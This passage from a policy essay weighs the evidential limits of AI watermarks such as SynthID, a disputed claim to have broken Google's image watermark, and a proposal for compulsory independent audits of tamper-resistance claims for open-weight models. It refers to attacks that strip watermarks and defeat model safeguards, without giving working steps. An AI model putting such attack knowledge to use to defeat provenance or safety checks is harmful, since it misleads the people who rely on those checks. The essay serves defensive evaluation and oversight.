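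Paraphrasing matters less in court than these percentages suggest. Because it can remove a watermark, a missing watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. But a prosecutor or a school usually relies on a watermark that is present, and the risks there are forgery, which the study didn't focus on, and false alarms. SynthID-Text flagged 5.4% of human texts after someone had paraphrased them. If a school checked 1,000 such essays and acted on every flag, it would wrongly accuse about 54 students.

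The researchers also found a fault in their own scoring method, which awarded up to 60 points across 12 criteria, three of them compulsory. They admit that the total couldn't fully show how useless a watermark was as evidence. A watermarking scheme can score points for good documentation while failing at its main job. Anyone who designs a certificate for safety claims will face the same problem.

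### The disputed break of Google's image watermark

Outsiders' claims need checking as well. In April 2026 a developer known as Aloshdenny said he had reverse-engineered SynthID, the watermark Google puts in AI-generated images. If he was right, the consequences would be large, because people had made more than 100 billion images and videos with Google's tools by that spring, according to Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026).

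Google spokesperson Myriam Khan said it is "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks", according to *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered*, TechYes' copy of an article from The Verge. The reporter hadn't tried the tool and couldn't vouch for it, but doubted that an unskilled person could download it and remove or add the watermark at will.

Khan's statement gives no figures and does not rule out a tool that works some of the time. Like a safety claim, the developer's claim needs to specify which images it covers, how many of them lost the watermark, and how much their quality dropped. Without this information, a third party cannot confirm either side's claims.

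Third parties can test attacks on image watermarks, though, because those watermarks have public checkers. According to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, anyone can upload an image to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made it. Gemini answers using both the watermark check and its own reasoning, so a tester would have to separate the two. OpenAI also uses SynthID in its images and has a public verification tool. Text has no public checker, so outsiders haven't had the same chance to determine what the attack by Omidi and colleagues does to Gemini's text watermark.

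### Whether every claim needs an auditor

A regulator could require every advertised safety property to come with a report from an independent team that has tried to defeat it. This would help because designers are seldom the best people to attack their own defences. Tramèr's group defeated image defences at a time when nearly all designers were running their own adaptive attacks.

Volunteer testing is patchy because academics attack what they can download and what is likely to lead to a paper. Several groups attacked RMU, but only one seems to have attacked the released models trained on filtered data, and no one has yet accepted the RepSelect designers' invitation to attack it. Mandatory testing would also cover claims about private systems, which volunteers can't test on their own.

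The main objection to an audit duty is cost. Computing is the cheap part, as the attacks on watermarks and filtered models showed. But few people can design a new attack for an unfamiliar defence, and an audit by anyone else could end up only repeating existing attacks. About half of the Code's signatories are small and recent companies. Many of them presumably build on a larger company's model, and the Code already lets them rely on that company's test results. An audit duty could work the same way, with one audit per method and a new one when the settings change.

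A second objection is that auditors would reject defences that are only partly useful. This summer a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell spread online. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that Google's watermark survived screenshots and sharing on several platforms, and showed that the picture was fake. A determined forger might have removed the mark or used a model without one, but this one apparently did neither, so the watermark was still useful.

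The objection holds only against an auditor who ignores the stated threat model. An auditor can confirm that a watermark survives screenshots without making any claim about skilled attackers, provided the certificate states that limit. Companies would then have a reason to claim less, as TAR's designers did after Qi's re-test. Their smaller claim is more useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on TAR. The danger is that a company will use the word "tamper-resistant" in its press release and mention the limits only in the technical annex.

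Designers sometimes do adversarial testing of their own defences well. Milis and colleagues, for example, published the adaptive attacks that did best against their defence. But readers can't easily tell such a test from the one that RepSelect's designers ran, in which knowing the defence made the attacker weaker. If designers release the weights, the code and the attack, others can judge the difference for much less than the price of an audit. This doesn't work for private models and detectors, which outsiders can't examine.

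A favourable audit report could also mislead people. TAR's original evaluation seemed thorough until Qi's group re-tested the method. An auditor should therefore state how much time and money the attackers spent, as the safe rating does with its fifteen minutes. The auditor should also give the date of the test, because attacks improve.

The case for compulsory audits is strongest where a failure can't be undone. A company can replace a weak text watermark, and the main damage is to people accused in the meantime. If the safeguard on an open-weight model fails, the developer can't recall the copies, so an audit after release can only record what attackers can already do. Outsiders tested TAR after its designers had published the weights. That did no harm with a research model of 8 billion weights, but a developer who relied on such a safeguard to justify releasing a far more capable model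 would need outside testing before release.
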